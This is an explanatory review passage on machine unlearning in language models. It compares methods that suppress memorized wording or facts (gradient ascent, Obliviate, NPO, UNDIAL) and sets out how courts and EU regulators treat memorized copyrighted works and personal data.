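Gradient ascent suppressed the document's wording more than retraining did, but the model still knew far more of the facts found only in that document than the retrained model did. It also lost about half of the facts it should have kept. A publisher who checked only for copying would think the method had worked very well, even though the model might still know a professor's personal details that appeared only in the deleted document.

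Gradient ascent closed about three quarters of the gap between the original and retrained models, so Jeung and colleagues slightly overstate its failure when they say that the methods largely fail to erase the underlying facts. They stopped each method once its score for facts unique to the retained documents fell below 70, so longer training might have removed more of the targeted facts but also more of the retained ones.

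### Aiming at the words or at the fact

*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) deliberately preserves a model's factual knowledge. The model should still be able to identify Harry Potter and answer questions about him, but it shouldn't recite the novels. Russinovich had earlier helped run the Harry Potter experiment, which aimed to remove all of a model's knowledge of the books.

The method picks a target token after every five tokens of the protected text. At each target, it takes the model's ten most likely predictions, deletes the top one, and rescales the rest to add up to one. For example, with only three candidates, if the model gives "pointing" a probability of 0.80, "looking" 0.15 and "staring" 0.05, the new goal is 0.75 for "looking" and 0.25 for "staring". A second loss keeps the predictions for the other tokens close to the original model's.

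Russinovich and Salem trained four models to recite invented articles of about 380 words, then applied their unlearning method, Obliviate. It cut the longest sequence of words that the models' output shared with an article from more than 360 to 4 or 5. For passages from well-known books that the models had already memorized, the longest shared sequence after unlearning was 2 to 5 words.

That score could make the method look better than it is if it counts unbroken runs of words, as such low figures suggest. A model that changed every sixth word and copied the rest would also never share more than five words in a row with the original, but it would still share most pairs of neighboring words. Russinovich and Salem report that the overlap in word pairs became negligible for the books, so the models seem to have written different text.

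The models' scores on four general benchmarks stayed within 1% of their earlier values. This suggests the models remained useful, but the benchmarks don't measure whether they still knew the plots. Russinovich and Salem aim only to prevent copying in ordinary use and accept that a determined attacker might still extract the text.

Suppressing exact wording does little for someone like Anna Keller, because the model can still state the same facts in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, in which the model is asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. After unlearning with NPO, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's new answer, "She mainly writes in English", was still correct.

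They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from the exact answer often goes to its paraphrases. Suppose the exact answer has a probability of 60%, its paraphrases 30% and wrong answers 10%. If training removes the exact answer and the others grow in proportion, the paraphrases rise to 75%. The model never produces the original sentence, but its chance of revealing the fact drops only from 90% to 75%. To prevent this, they also make the model unlearn its own most confident answers.

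Another method targets facts while trying to preserve fluent language. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a copy of the model that spreads its attention more evenly over the earlier words in the text. This hurts the copy's predictions of factual words, such as names, much more than those of words like "is" and "the". They then train the model to imitate this copy on the forget set. In a test of forgetting 20 TOFU authors, one version of the method scored 78.2 for forgetting and 73.3 for general usefulness, compared with 70.4 and 57.0 for a version of NPO.

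### Similarities of style and story

A model can closely imitate an author without copying any sentence. In June 2026, Scharrenberg and Sun tested this in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, using works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into English and modern Dutch. The works are out of copyright and stand in for protected ones. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 500 excerpts, then used NPO to make it forget about 130 of them.

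A judge model scored how closely the outputs matched the source passages on features such as narrative voice, characters and plot, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). Before unlearning, the fine-tuned model copied almost everything. After NPO, exact copying stopped. Scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35, and those for characters, plot, scenes and setting to between 0.15 and 0.35. The original Llama model had averaged 0.18 for style in English and 0.08 in Dutch, so Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that traces of the works remain.

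The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the models didn't get the same prompts. The original model got abstract scenarios, while the unlearned model got questions from its training data, which asked for a scene in the style of a particular work or author and mentioned its characters, settings or events. Those hints would probably raise the score even of a model never trained on the work. Some of the authors also had other books in the retain set, and a model could legitimately learn their style from those. Comparing the unlearned model with one fine-tuned only on the retained excerpts and given the same prompts would show how much of the similarity came from the forgotten works.

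It is also unclear how much of this similarity matters legally. Copyright generally doesn't protect style, though it can cover distinctive characters and the detailed development of a plot. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts would have to validate any link between their scores and infringement.

### Choosing the documents to forget

Even if everyone agrees that only the wording should be removed, the developer still has to decide which documents to use for unlearning. In an August 2026 study, Jha and colleagues found song lyrics in a Python file and a sandwich review. Their study also shows how quickly a text can spread. Morgan Wallen released the song "Smile" on December 31, 2024. In a January 2025 web crawl, every part of the lyrics fell within a 50-word run that matched text in the crawl, and some of those runs appeared at least 10,000 times.

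Jha and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the forget set, using songs from the American charts and 50 books. Some methods searched the training text for passages resembling the requested works. Another, the stress test mentioned earlier, used the exact passages from the final evaluation. The table gives the reduction in passages the models could reproduce, averaged over three models. UNDIAL is an unlearning method that trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions.

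| Source of the forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search of pretraining text | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Keyword search of pretraining text | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Exact test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| Exact test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Exact test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% |

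With the same forget set, UNDIAL almost eliminated the requested works from the model, while SimNPO hardly affected them. A weak result may therefore come from the unlearning method rather than the developer's choice of documents. UNDIAL also damaged other works as much with the searched passages as it did in the stress test.

A music publisher may welcome this collateral damage, because the other songs are mostly under copyright too. The damage matters more for the books, most of which are in the public domain and free to quote. The models retained knowledge of the works better than the wording. With UNDIAL and the exact test passages, accuracy on questions such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep fell by only 2.6 points on average. With SimNPO it fell by 9.6 points, mainly because one model lost almost 22 points.

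Finding every copy of a text might not be enough to stop a model from reproducing it. Jha and colleagues cite *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), which found that models can complete passages word for word even after researchers remove exact matches from the training data. Near-copies and overlapping fragments can supply enough of the text.

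Cooper and colleagues saw a simpler version of this with Phi 4, whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. The model could still complete a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that were probably in its training data from other sources. A model can therefore fail a verbatim test for a book it was never trained on.

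### What courts and regulators require

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. If it is, stopping the model from outputting the work isn't enough, because the model would still be a copy.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, the court held that memorizing song lyrics in a model's weights counts as reproduction, even if the lyrics exist there only as probabilities. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining doesn't cover this memorization, and that the company is responsible, not the user who enters the prompt. The case was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

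The Munich reasoning implies removal as the target, but only for the wording. The model could still know what each song is about.

The High Court in London took a narrower view the same month, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The court held that a model isn't an infringing copy of works it doesn't store or reproduce. On this view, if the weights contain no copy, a developer has nothing to remove from them, and the remaining target is to keep protected images out of the outputs.

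The two rulings rest partly on different facts. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, while the London court accepted that the model in its case held no copies of the photographs. But the Munich court also treated a work encoded as probabilities as a copy, which makes it much easier to establish that a model contains one.

American courts have focused on training and outputs. Ahmed and colleagues describe two decisions, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. This points towards non-disclosure as the target, since a developer is in a much stronger legal position if its model doesn't give users substantial passages, whatever the weights contain.

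Cooper and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue that the weights could still matter in the United States because Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Courts have so far resisted arguments of this kind. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer distributes the memorized text along with the weights. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order infringing copies destroyed.

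Cooper and colleagues point out, however, that memorization varies so much from one book to another that a class action on behalf of all authors would be hard to sustain. They also think the developer bears more responsibility if a simple prompt produces the text, and the user bears more if it takes thousands of attempts.

For personal data, exact wording hardly matters. In *Opinion 28/2024*, published in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that regulators can't assume a model is anonymous just because it stores numbers instead of records. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of getting it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

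Of the three targets, the Board's test is closest to resistance to recovery, applied to facts. It is less strict than Deeb and Roger's standard of zero information because it tolerates an insignificant risk, and the result can depend on who has access to the model. Suppose a model refuses to give Anna Keller's diagnosis but reveals it after a little fine-tuning on other people's records. If anyone can download the weights, the model would probably fail the test. If only the developer can fine-tune it, the developer has a better argument, but would still have to show that no ordinary user could get the diagnosis by rephrasing the question.
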